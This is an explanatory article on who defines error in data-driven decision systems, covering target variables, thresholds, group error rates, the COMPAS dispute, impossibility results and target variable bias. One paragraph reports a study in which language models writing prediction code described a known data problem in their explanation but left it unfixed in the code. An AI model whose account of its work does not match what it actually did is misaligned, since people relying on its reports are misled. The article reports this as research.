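# Who Defines Error in Data-Driven Decision Systems, and Whose Harms Get Counted

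## What counts as an error, and who decides

Data-driven decision systems use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or extra medical care. These models are formulas that a computer fits to records of past cases. They turn facts about a new person into a score, usually an estimate of how likely some outcome is. An error is a mismatch between the prediction and the recorded outcome, and people choose which outcome to predict. A lender that predicts missed payments and a lender that predicts profit will disagree about which applicants they misjudged, even if their applicants and records are identical. Researchers study who chooses the outcome and the measure of error, and which harms go uncounted as a result.

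### From a goal to a decision

A bank that wants a model for small personal loans starts with a goal, such as lending at a profit, lending more without raising losses, or lending only to people who can carry the debt. The bank's data doesn't record any of these goals directly, so somebody has to replace the goal with a target variable, the outcome the model will predict. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank that turns "creditworthiness" into the probability of a missed payment. Another bank might choose default within two years, or profit per loan. A borrower who pays late every month, with a fee each time, but eventually clears the debt is a bad risk if the target is missed payments, a good one if it is default, and possibly the bank's best customer if it is profit.

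Loan default is a less clean target for prediction than it first appears, as the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes, because it depends partly on the interest rate and repayment schedule, which the bank sets. The textbook also warns that more data cannot fix a poor target. The form of the target also matters. Black and colleagues cite work on choosing taxpayers to audit, in which predicting the amount of misreported tax selected very different people from predicting whether that amount exceeded a limit.

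The label is the recorded value of the target variable for one person. The bank's label is an entry in a loan-servicing system, and somebody decided how that system treats a payment holiday, a disputed bill or a debt sold to a collector.

The next choice is the loss, the penalty that the fitting procedure minimizes. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common choice is log loss. If the model gives a borrower a default probability *p*, the penalty is −ln(*p*) when the borrower defaults and −ln(1 − *p*) when the borrower repays. A defaulter given a probability of 10% adds 2.30, and one given 80% adds 0.22. A repayer given 90% also adds 2.30, so the two kinds of mistake count equally unless the modeller reweights them. The procedure averages these penalties over everyone in the data. If a group makes up 2% of the records, the model can fit that group badly with very little effect on the average.

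To turn scores into decisions, the bank needs a threshold, such as refusing everyone who scores above 20%. A method for deriving medical thresholds from probabilities and patients' interests has existed since 1975, but *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) concludes that practice has generally not followed it. The paper describes a threshold of 0.017 that applies to every patient regardless of age or other illnesses, and reports finding no rationale for it in the documentation.

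Finally, the bank decides how to judge the finished model by choosing which metric to report and which groups, if any, to report it for separately.

### One model, several error rates

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would default, a base rate of 10%. The model refuses 150 applicants, 60 of whom would have defaulted. The other counts follow by subtraction, and the resulting table is called a confusion matrix.

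| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Approved | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Here the model flags people as likely defaulters, and being flagged hurts them. The 90 false positives are denied loans they would have repaid. The 40 false negatives get loans and default, which costs the bank money and can leave the borrowers with debts and damaged credit records.

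- Accuracy is the share of all applicants whom the model classifies correctly: (60 + 810) / 1,000 = 87%.
- The false positive rate is the share of repayers whom the model refuses: 90 / 900 = 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom the model approves: 40 / 100 = 40%.
- Precision is the share of refusals that were right: 60 / 150 = 40%.

A bank that approved everyone would be right about the 900 applicants who repay and wrong about the 100 who do not, so its accuracy would be 90%, three percentage points higher than the model's. Compared with approving everyone, each refusal adds a correct decision if the applicant would have defaulted and removes one if the applicant would have repaid. Refusals therefore raise accuracy only when precision, the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, is above 50%.

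The bank may still want the model. It avoids 60 bad loans but rejects 90 good ones, so the bank gains if a default costs more than one and a half times what a good loan earns. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts rejecting a good borrower and approving a bad one as equal errors.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. The same 90 people can be correctly described as 9% of all applicants, 10% of those who would repay, or 60% of those the bank refused. A bank that wants to look careful will quote the 9% or the 10%, but a refused applicant would probably care more about the 60%.

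### Who gets to choose

The organisation that commissions a system sets the goal and can also set the target variable and the threshold, but it often buys a product instead. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that an organisation that starts using AI rarely makes all the relevant decisions itself. The vendor has already made many of them, and some of their effects appear only once the system is in use.

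Modellers choose the loss and the labels, and they often settle the target too when they decide which data are usable. Choosing a target is hard even for people with technical training. Black and colleagues worked with 37 graduate students who had all already taken at least one machine-learning course. They gave the students a lecture on how design choices cause harm, then asked teams to specify a prediction task. The finance team proposed to assess "creditworthiness", a goal they still had to turn into a target. On the organ-transplant team, some students wanted to predict who *would* receive an organ, while others wanted to decide who *should*.

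Language models now make some of these choices too. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. In each setting, past decisions had changed the recorded outcomes. A child whose case the agency investigated may have received services that prevented a second report, so a model trained on the raw record can mark that child as low-risk. One remedy is to train only on cases the agency did not investigate. Without a hint, none of the six older models' responses dealt with the problem in child welfare or health care. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it.

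Full instructions brought the success rate to 99–100%, and for the newer models a plain description of how decisions affect outcomes was nearly always enough. That returns responsibility to whoever writes the request. Analysts may not challenge the outcome measure an AI agent favours, either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the measure that researchers had told their AI agent to favour.

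Regulators seldom pick a target variable. They can forbid certain inputs, and they can require firms to report a particular metric for particular groups.

The people a system judges usually have no say in what counts as an error. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that a loan applicant can tell a loan officer about a mistake in the credit file, but may have no equivalent opportunity in an automated process. Disputing the target is harder still. The chapter observes that once an organisation relies on prediction, deliberation is largely about the choice of target. Applicants are not normally included in that deliberation, though they may well want a different target.

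Companies sometimes let outsiders examine their models. In 2020 the lender Upstart, the civil-rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed on an investigation of Upstart's lending model, as Black and colleagues recount. The investigators found a legally relevant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They then looked for a less discriminatory alternative, a different model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap. They found a candidate that performed somewhat worse, but Upstart had updated its model before they finished. Their search also varied only the model's inputs and did not change the target it was trained to predict.

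### Four ways a harm goes uncounted

An error rate can omit a harm because the records hold the wrong outcome, nobody observes the outcome, an average hides the harm, or nobody treats the harm as an error.

Police departments cannot observe all crime, so a model meant to predict crime often predicts arrest, which depends on where officers patrol and whom they choose to arrest. Arrest is a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for one that is hard to measure. If officers arrest people in one neighbourhood for conduct they overlook in another, each extra arrest confirms the model's prediction. Testing the model on data from the same records does not help. Passi and Barocas (2019) write in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that when training and test data contain the same mislabelling, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes." The best-known case of a misleading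 proxy is a US health algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost as a stand-in for need.

No real bank could complete the loan table. It would see that 40 of its 850 approved applicants defaulted, a rate of 4.7%, but it would never learn whether the 150 refused applicants would have repaid. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. Without knowing this, the bank could not calculate any of the four rates above, and its records would list the 90 people it wrongly refused only as refusals.

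An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose that 40 of the 900 people who would repay belong to a minority, and the model refuses 20 of them, a false positive rate of 50%. It also wrongly refuses 70 of the other 860, a rate of 8.1%, so the overall rate is still 10%. Reporting the groups separately would expose the gap, but with only 40 people, the 50% figure has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way, and the margin would be wider for a smaller group. Such an underrepresented group has too few people in the data for the model to learn its patterns well, or for anyone to measure its error rate precisely.

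Some harms come from correct predictions. Passi and Barocas discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. In the account they quote, a school takes a $20,000 scholarship that would cover one needy student's tuition and splits it among four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year, and over four years the school gains $240,000. The needy student loses the place because the predictions are correct, so no error rate for the model will include the loss. A more accurate model might make such losses more common, and preventing them would require changing the goal.

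### Kinds of harm

Most of these examples involve harms of allocation, in which a system withholds a loan, a place or a treatment. A harm of service quality occurs when people can use a system but it works worse for them, as when the speech recognition in a video interview garbles some accents more than others. Harms of representation concern how a system depicts people. A tool that summarizes candidates might describe men as leaders and equally experienced women as helpful, which would be a harm even if they all got interviews.

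These kinds of harm can overlap, since a garbled transcript may lose somebody a job. Some are easier to include in an error rate than others. Allocation decisions at least produce a record of who got what, but a demeaning description often has no label until somebody decides what counts as demeaning and pays people to mark it.

### The terms of discrimination law

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes disparate impact as a facially neutral practice that falls more harshly on a protected group, which can be unlawful without proof of intent. The practice is lawful if the employer can justify it and nobody shows a less discriminatory alternative. The disparate impact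 doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991, as the human-resources association SHRM recounts.

A target variable can lead to either kind of claim. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform colleagues in other respects. Passi and Barocas add that an employer could pick such a target on purpose. This would be disparate treatment, but it would be hard to prove.

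The usual measure of a gap is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule in section 4D of the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Code of Federal Regulations (2016)), agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule concerns employment, but its arithmetic also works for the loan example. Suppose the bank refuses 100 of 800 majority applicants and 50 of 200 minority applicants. The approval rates are 87.5% and 75%, so the ratio is 0.86. The bank passes even though it refuses minority applicants at twice the rate (25% versus 12.5%), because the rule compares approval rates.

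Investigators can calculate an impact ratio without knowing who would have repaid, so they can use it where selective labels make error rates impossible to calculate. For the same reason, the ratio cannot show whether a refusal was wrongful or sound. The further question is whether a screening device does "actually measure what the job requires", as Burrows (2026) puts it in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

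Federal agencies spent much of 2026 withdrawing from disparate impact. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation, including the Uniform Guidelines, rests on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. The National Women's Law Center (2026) replied that such an opinion changes neither the statute nor the case law, which is right for private lawsuits. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and the EEOC says the rescission would not change other agencies' use of the Guidelines.

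The rules on credit have changed faster. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* summarises the new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026. Opponents have sued but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing will run into January 2027.

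## Theory: whose costs set the threshold, and why group error rates conflict

A lender can choose its threshold with a rule from decision theory, but not with an impact ratio. The rule requires only the cost of each kind of mistake, and the resulting threshold changes a great deal depending on whose costs are included.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Suppose a model gives an applicant a probability *r* of defaulting, and the probability is right. If the bank approves the applicant, it makes a false negative with probability *r*, at a cost of c_FN. If the bank refuses, it makes a false positive with probability 1 − *r*, at a cost of c_FP. Refusing is cheaper on average when *r* × c_FN is larger than (1 − *r*) × c_FP, which rearranges to:

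*r* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a more general version with terms for the benefits of correct decisions. It reduces to this one when those terms are zero.

If a bank loses $6,000 on a default and forgoes $1,500 of profit when it refuses a good borrower, its threshold for refusing a loan is a default risk of 1,500 / 7,500, or 20%. These amounts leave out harm to the applicant. Someone the bank wrongly refuses may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, or go without the car they need to get to work. If that harm comes to $2,500, including it raises the threshold to 40%. But default also hurts borrowers, through fees and damaged credit, and adding $4,000 for that lowers the threshold to about 29%.

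| Costs counted | Refusing someone who would repay | Approving someone who would default | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's only | $1,500 | $6,000 | 20% |
| Plus harm to refused borrowers | $4,000 | $6,000 | 40% |
| Plus harm to borrowers who default | $4,000 | $10,000 | 29% |

An applicant with a 35% risk gets a loan only under the second set of costs. Counting more harms can therefore loosen or tighten lending, and nobody can tell which without estimating how large those harms are.

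At the same prices, the net benefit of the model in the earlier loan table depends on whose harm counts. The model kept out 60 defaulters and turned away 90 good borrowers. Compared with approving everyone, it saves the bank $360,000 and costs it $135,000, a net benefit of $225,000. Counting the harm to the refused borrowers raises the cost of the 90 wrong refusals to $360,000, which reduces the net benefit to zero. Counting the defaulters' harm as well raises the net benefit to $240,000.

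The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the relative harms it implies. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) discusses diabetes screening, where a flag helps the patient by leading to a test. It takes 1.5% as the risk above which a typical patient benefits. That threshold makes sense only if missing a case is about 66 times as bad as giving an unneeded test.

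In criminal justice, estimates of these costs differ widely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to flag a future offender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging someone. Those ratios imply thresholds from 28% down to about 6%. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that gives more weight to the harm of detention. They asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents rated even short jail stays as so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing risk tool can identify people who should be detained before trial.

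The formula assumes that a mistake is equally harmful to anyone who suffers it. But a refusal may harm an applicant with no other offers much more than one who has three. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such differences could justify different thresholds for different groups. They also note that a lender may not have enough capital to make every worthwhile loan, and that the best threshold for a bank may not be the best one for society.

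### The COMPAS dispute

Much of the theory about group error rates grew out of an argument over COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. A high score can hurt the defendant because judges may consult it when deciding on release or sentencing.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The tool's precision was similar for both races, since 63% of the Black defendants it flagged reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants it flagged. Its error rates differed much more. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did, it had missed 28% of Black and 48% of white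 defendants.

Northpointe answered that the tool's similar precision across groups showed it was unbiased. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy the judges who use the scores, but that defendants wrongly labeled as future criminals would see it very differently. A judge wants to know how often flags are right, while a defendant who would not reoffend is concerned with the chance of being flagged anyway.

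According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset that raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted precision, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the gap that ProPublica reported remains after the correction.

### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's could not both be equal across groups. To illustrate with loans, suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 50% of the first group and 20% of the second would default. In each group, the model refuses 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it refuses would have defaulted. In the first group it therefore refuses 20% of the people who would repay, compared with 5% in the second.

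| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and refused | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay, but refused | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A good borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B, although precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups. Group A has more defaulters, so with both rates equal it has more wrong refusals, spread over fewer good borrowers.

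To get the general formula, write *p* for the base rate, FNR for the false negative rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for precision. The model correctly refuses a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong refusals by the share who would repay, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

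If two groups have different base rates, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ. The bank can choose which, but some choices are unattractive. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5% at the same precision, it would have to approve 80% of that group's defaulters. It could instead let group B's false positive rate rise to 20%, but then half of its refusals in group B would be wrong. Chouldechova thinks giving up equal precision may sometimes be the best option, and a decision-maker can do this by setting a different threshold for each group.

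In the Broward data, which still contained ProPublica's error, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, these base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

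Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
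- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

No scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

The proof starts from calibration, which makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people who default. Let *y* be the average score of defaulters and *x* the average score of repayers, the same in both groups. Then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p* in each group, where *p* is the group's base rate. With a base rate of 50%, this means *x* = 1 − *y*. With a base rate of 20%, it means *x* = (1 − *y*)/4. If defaulters average 60%, repayers must average 40% in the first group and 10% in the second, which breaks the third condition. Both equations hold only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

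Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a method can nearly meet all three conditions only if it comes close to one of the exceptions. Their theorem also applies to human judgement, so replacing a model with loan officers would not avoid the conflict.

These results use recorded base rates. Chouldechova warns that rearrest is not the same as reoffending, and cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, this label bias could create part of the difference in base rates, and so part of the conflict.

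### The case for equal error rates

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two rules. *Equalized odds* requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, and that people who would default do too. *Equal opportunity* requires this only for people who would repay. If a flag means refusal, equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

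Their main argument is that both criteria give lenders a reason to collect better data. A lender that maximizes profit may find that predicting well for a small group isn't worth the effort, and the good borrowers in that group then go without loans. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve as large a share of good borrowers in that group as in other groups. If it can't tell them from defaulters, it approves some defaulters too and bears the losses, which better data could reduce. Equalized odds creates a stronger incentive, because the lender must treat everyone as if its predictions for them were as poor as those for the hardest group to predict.

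Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much each rule would cost a lender. They assumed the lender would profit from any applicant with less than an 18% risk of falling at least 90 days behind on some account. With one threshold for all races, Black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would not default.

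| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

These percentages measure the lender's costs and leave out what creditworthy applicants lose when they are refused, so they cannot show whether society as a whole loses too much under a rule. In this example, the lender can satisfy equalized odds only by deciding some cases at random.

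The incentive argument matters most for underrepresented groups, but the rule is also hardest to apply to them. Hardt and colleagues assume that the lender knows each group's error rates exactly. With the 40 minority repayers in the earlier example and a margin of error of 15 points either way, a lender could not tell whether it was complying.

### The case against

Corbett-Davies and Goel object that error rates can differ even when a decision-maker treats equally risky people identically. Suppose every applicant has a default risk of either 10% or 40%, the scores are exactly right, and the bank refuses everyone above 20%. If half the applicants in one group and a tenth in another are high-risk, the false positive rates are 40% and 7%. The bank could equalize them only by approving high-risk people in the first group or refusing low-risk people in the second. Economists call this problem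 *infra-marginality*. An error rate averages over everyone the bank refuses, while unfair treatment would show up among applicants close to the threshold.

In the Broward data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose the right threshold for detention is 25%. Equal false positive rates would require thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (They print these numbers the other way round, but their explanation only works in this order.) Courts would detain some white defendants whose risk was too low to justify detention. They would also release some high-risk Black defendants, whose victims would often live in the same communities as the defendants.

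A worse way to equalize the rates is to make one group's scores less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually blurred the scores of Black defendants by averaging high and low risks together. The false positive rates became equal once those scores were barely better than chance at ranking who would reoffend. Courts using those scores would be choosing which Black defendants to detain largely by chance.

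The diabetes example leads to the same conclusion with a better-measured outcome, because everyone in the survey had a blood test. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that screening at the 1.5% risk threshold would miss 1.7% of white patients and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who have diabetes. Equalizing those rates would mean screening white patients above 0.9% risk and Asian patients above 2.5%. That would lead to unnecessary tests for some white patients and missed tests for some Asian patients who need them.

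This objection assumes that the starting threshold is right for the people it affects. That is plausible for diabetes, where the patient bears most of the costs and gets most of the benefit. It is much less plausible for a bank that uses 20% because it ignores its applicants' losses. If counting those losses as well would put the threshold at 29%, raising one group's threshold to that level helps that group, even if the bank does it only to equalize error rates. Lowering the other group's threshold would still do harm. The better remedy is to move everyone to 29%, which leaves the error rates unequal.

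Calibration, which defenders of COMPAS preferred, is a weak safeguard too. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by postal code alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank can still use the scores to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

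Comparing error rates is more informative when there is no reason for the task to be harder in one group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite speech-recognition systems that made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, probably because the training data contained too little Black speech. In lending or medicine, the underlying risks may differ between groups, so a gap in error rates needs further investigation.

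Hardt and colleagues proved that an investigation of a score's fairness has to look beyond scores, outcomes and group membership. They compared two hypothetical cases. In the first, the best score relies partly on a trait such as the language a family speaks at home, which predicts the outcome only because it indicates the person's group. In the second, the best score relies on a trait such as income, which directly affects loan repayment and happens to differ between groups. Many people would call the first score unfair and the second acceptable. Yet the scores, outcomes and groups have the same statistical pattern in both cases, so no test that uses only those three can distinguish them.

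### Society's objective and the designer's

In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) start with the outcomes society wants, including how it wants them distributed between groups, and ask what a designer with those preferences would do. The designer would train the most accurate model possible, using every informative characteristic, and then change the threshold to pursue equity. Caring more about a disadvantaged group would not change the training.

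They say this holds even when the data are biased. In their hiring example, an employer predicts performance reviews that may understate some workers' productivity. The employer should keep the model, because it still ranks people within each group as well as the data allow, and lower the hiring threshold for the group whose productivity is understated. To do that well, the employer needs to know roughly how large the bias is and be able to set different thresholds for different groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that US courts often apply heightened scrutiny to explicit uses of race.

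Most designers are private firms with their own aims, so Rambachan and colleagues also model a regulator that oversees firms, some of which want to discriminate. If firms keep their methods secret, the regulator does best by restricting which characteristics they can use, even though this reduces accuracy somewhat. If firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator in the model can eliminate discrimination while allowing any characteristic that predicts the outcome, because it can see when a firm uses one for another purpose.

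The result is less useful for the bank in the threshold example, because Rambachan and colleagues assume that the regulator has the same goals as a firm that doesn't discriminate. A bank that treats all races alike but ignores the $2,500 its refusals cost applicants would pass their audit. Disclosure would reveal the bank's 20% threshold, but someone would still have to argue that the threshold was wrong.

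Narayanan thinks people in this debate expect too much of algorithms. He sees fairness as a property of the whole decision-making system, including its staff, rules and appeals process, and considers it a category error to look for fairness in a model's statistics. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, he argues, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to giving them no effective way to challenge a score.

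He also cites evidence that the effects of a score depend on who uses it. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. The disparity came from how judges responded to the scores rather than from a more biased tool, so an audit of the scores alone would have missed it.

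Error rates are still useful. Narayanan treats them as diagnostics that can reveal a problem, but objects to using them as constraints that a model must satisfy. He also wants more work like Stevenson and Mayson's on the costs behind a threshold. He is therefore close to Corbett-Davies and Goel on method, though he would leave much more of the decision about values to democratic politics.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

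Companies and governments often say they must give up accuracy to achieve fairness. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) quotes versions of this claim from a 2020 Google white paper and a 2023 call for research from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

The claim is true in a narrow sense. If a model is already the most accurate one available by some measure, adding a requirement cannot improve it by that measure and may make it worse. But a firm rarely knows that its model is the best available. Cofone points to research on *model multiplicity*, the finding that many models can fit the same data about equally well. Some of these models have smaller gaps between groups than others, so a firm may be able to reduce a gap with little or no loss of accuracy.

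Cofone mainly objects that accuracy is measured against recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 minority applicants would default, but the records wrongly mark another 10 as defaulters. Measured against those records, a model that refuses all 30 is 100% accurate, even though it wrongly refuses 10 people. A model that refuses only the 20 makes no mistakes but is scored as 90% accurate. Anyone who relied on the records would conclude that fairness had reduced accuracy by ten percentage points.

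Cofone goes too far when he adds that accuracy can't conflict with definitions such as equalized odds because they are themselves about accuracy. Those definitions require equal accuracy across groups, which a firm can achieve by predicting worse for one group, as the blurred Broward scores show. A fairness rule won't necessarily help when the records are biased, either, because a firm that equalizes error rates using the wrong outcome may move its decisions further from the right one.

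The trade-off can be real when the outcome is well measured. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared diabetes models with and without race and ethnicity as inputs. Leaving them out, which many people would consider fairer, would cause nearly 14% of Asian patients to miss a screening likely to benefit them and about 9% of white patients to have one they did not need.

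## Theory: when the recorded outcome is not the outcome that matters

A blood test for diabetes measures almost exactly what a doctor wants to know, but few of the labels used to train models match the outcome that matters so closely. Hospitals record diagnoses and bills, which depend on who sees a doctor as well as on who is ill. Employers record managers' reviews, which depend partly on the manager. A model can predict such labels accurately and with good calibration, and using it to allocate help can still direct that help to the wrong people.

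### Equal need, unequal records

Suppose a health system offers extra care to patients it flags as having serious needs. Two groups have 1,000 patients each, and 200 patients in each group need the care. Patients in group A see doctors often, and doctors have recorded the need of 180 of the 200. Patients in group B see doctors less often, and doctors have recorded the need of only 100. The health system then trains a model that predicts these records perfectly.

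| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need the care | 200 | 200 |
| Patients whose need doctors recorded | 180 | 100 |
| Model's errors, measured against the records | 0 | 0 |
| Patients in need whom the model misses | 20 | 100 |
| True false negative rate | 10% | 50% |

The model satisfies equalized odds and all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, because perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to their theorem. An auditor with only the records would find nothing wrong, and might even conclude that group B is healthier, since its recorded base rate is 10% and group A's is 18%.

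The problem is the same for real models, which predict imperfectly. Suppose that in each group, half the patients with a particular set of symptoms need the care. At the same recording rates, 45% of these patients in group A and 25% in group B have a recorded need. A model that can tell the groups apart, perhaps from postal codes, will give them scores of 45% and 25%, and both scores are calibrated. With a threshold of 30%, the patients in group A get the care and the equally ill patients in group B do not. If the model could not tell the groups apart, and equal numbers in each had these symptoms, it would score them all at 35% and they would all get the care.

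### Five sources of target variable bias

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use the term *target variable bias* for systematic differences between the outcome experts care about and the label a model predicts. They identify five sources. The example above shows measurement error, which can affect any model. The other four arise only when the decision affects the outcome, as decisions about loans or treatments do.

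In Zhang and Coston's child-welfare task, past decisions had changed the recorded outcomes, a problem called intervention effects that language models often missed. Suppose 100 patients each have a 60% chance of an emergency admission, and visits from a nurse reduce it to 20%. The hospital then records about 20 admissions. A model trained on those records rates similar patients as fairly low-risk, so they may get no visits. Guerdan and colleagues cite research showing that such models systematically underestimate risk for the high-risk people who respond best to help. The right outcome to predict depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whom to help needs to know each patient's risk without help, while a bank deciding whom to lend to needs to know each applicant's risk of default if given the loan.

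The remaining three sources are easiest to tell apart in lending. Selective labels, the missing outcomes of refused applicants, would do little harm by themselves. If a bank approved applicants at random, it would have less data but still a representative sample. Selection bias arises because approval depended on the applicants' traits. A bank that mostly approved salaried homeowners has few self-employed renters to learn from, and its model may predict badly for them.

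Confounding arises when something missing from the data affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose a loan officer interviews applicants whose files look identical and approves those who seem secure in their jobs. Of these, 5% default, while 15% of the others would have. A model trained on the bank's records learns the 5% rate and applies it to everyone with that file. Reweighting the records can correct for selection on recorded traits, for example by giving more weight to approved renters if the bank approved few of them, but it can't correct for what the officer learned in the interviews, because the records don't include it.

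Guerdan and colleagues distinguish measurement, which is choosing a label to stand for the outcome, from prediction of that label. Testing a model on records held back from training checks only the prediction. One way to examine the measurement is to ask which concerns would remain if the model predicted its label perfectly. In the example above, the 100 patients in group B would still be missed.

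### Predicting what would have happened

Labels can measure the wrong outcome for a decision even when every record is correct. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that doctors usually want to predict a counterfactual outcome, one that would occur under conditions different from those in the data. He calls the mismatch between that outcome and the recorded one *target specification bias*.

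In 1995, the computer scientist Rich Caruana was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.86, meaning that it had an 86% chance of ranking a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor. But another model trained on the same data predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Physicians said this was probably because hospitals often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The deaths were counted correctly, but a hospital that used the predictions to decide admissions could have turned asthmatics away because earlier patients like them had survived with intensive care.

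In Guerdan and colleagues' terms, this is an intervention effect. Tal argues that machine-learning researchers usually call a model accurate if its predictions match its labels, whereas a doctor would call a blood test inaccurate if its readings were systematically off. By the doctor's standard, the network's AUC of 0.86 overstates how well it measured the risk that mattered for admission. Better record-keeping would not help, because the records were correct. Tal proposes that developers report accuracy against the outcome decision-makers have in mind, such as mortality if every patient received the same care.

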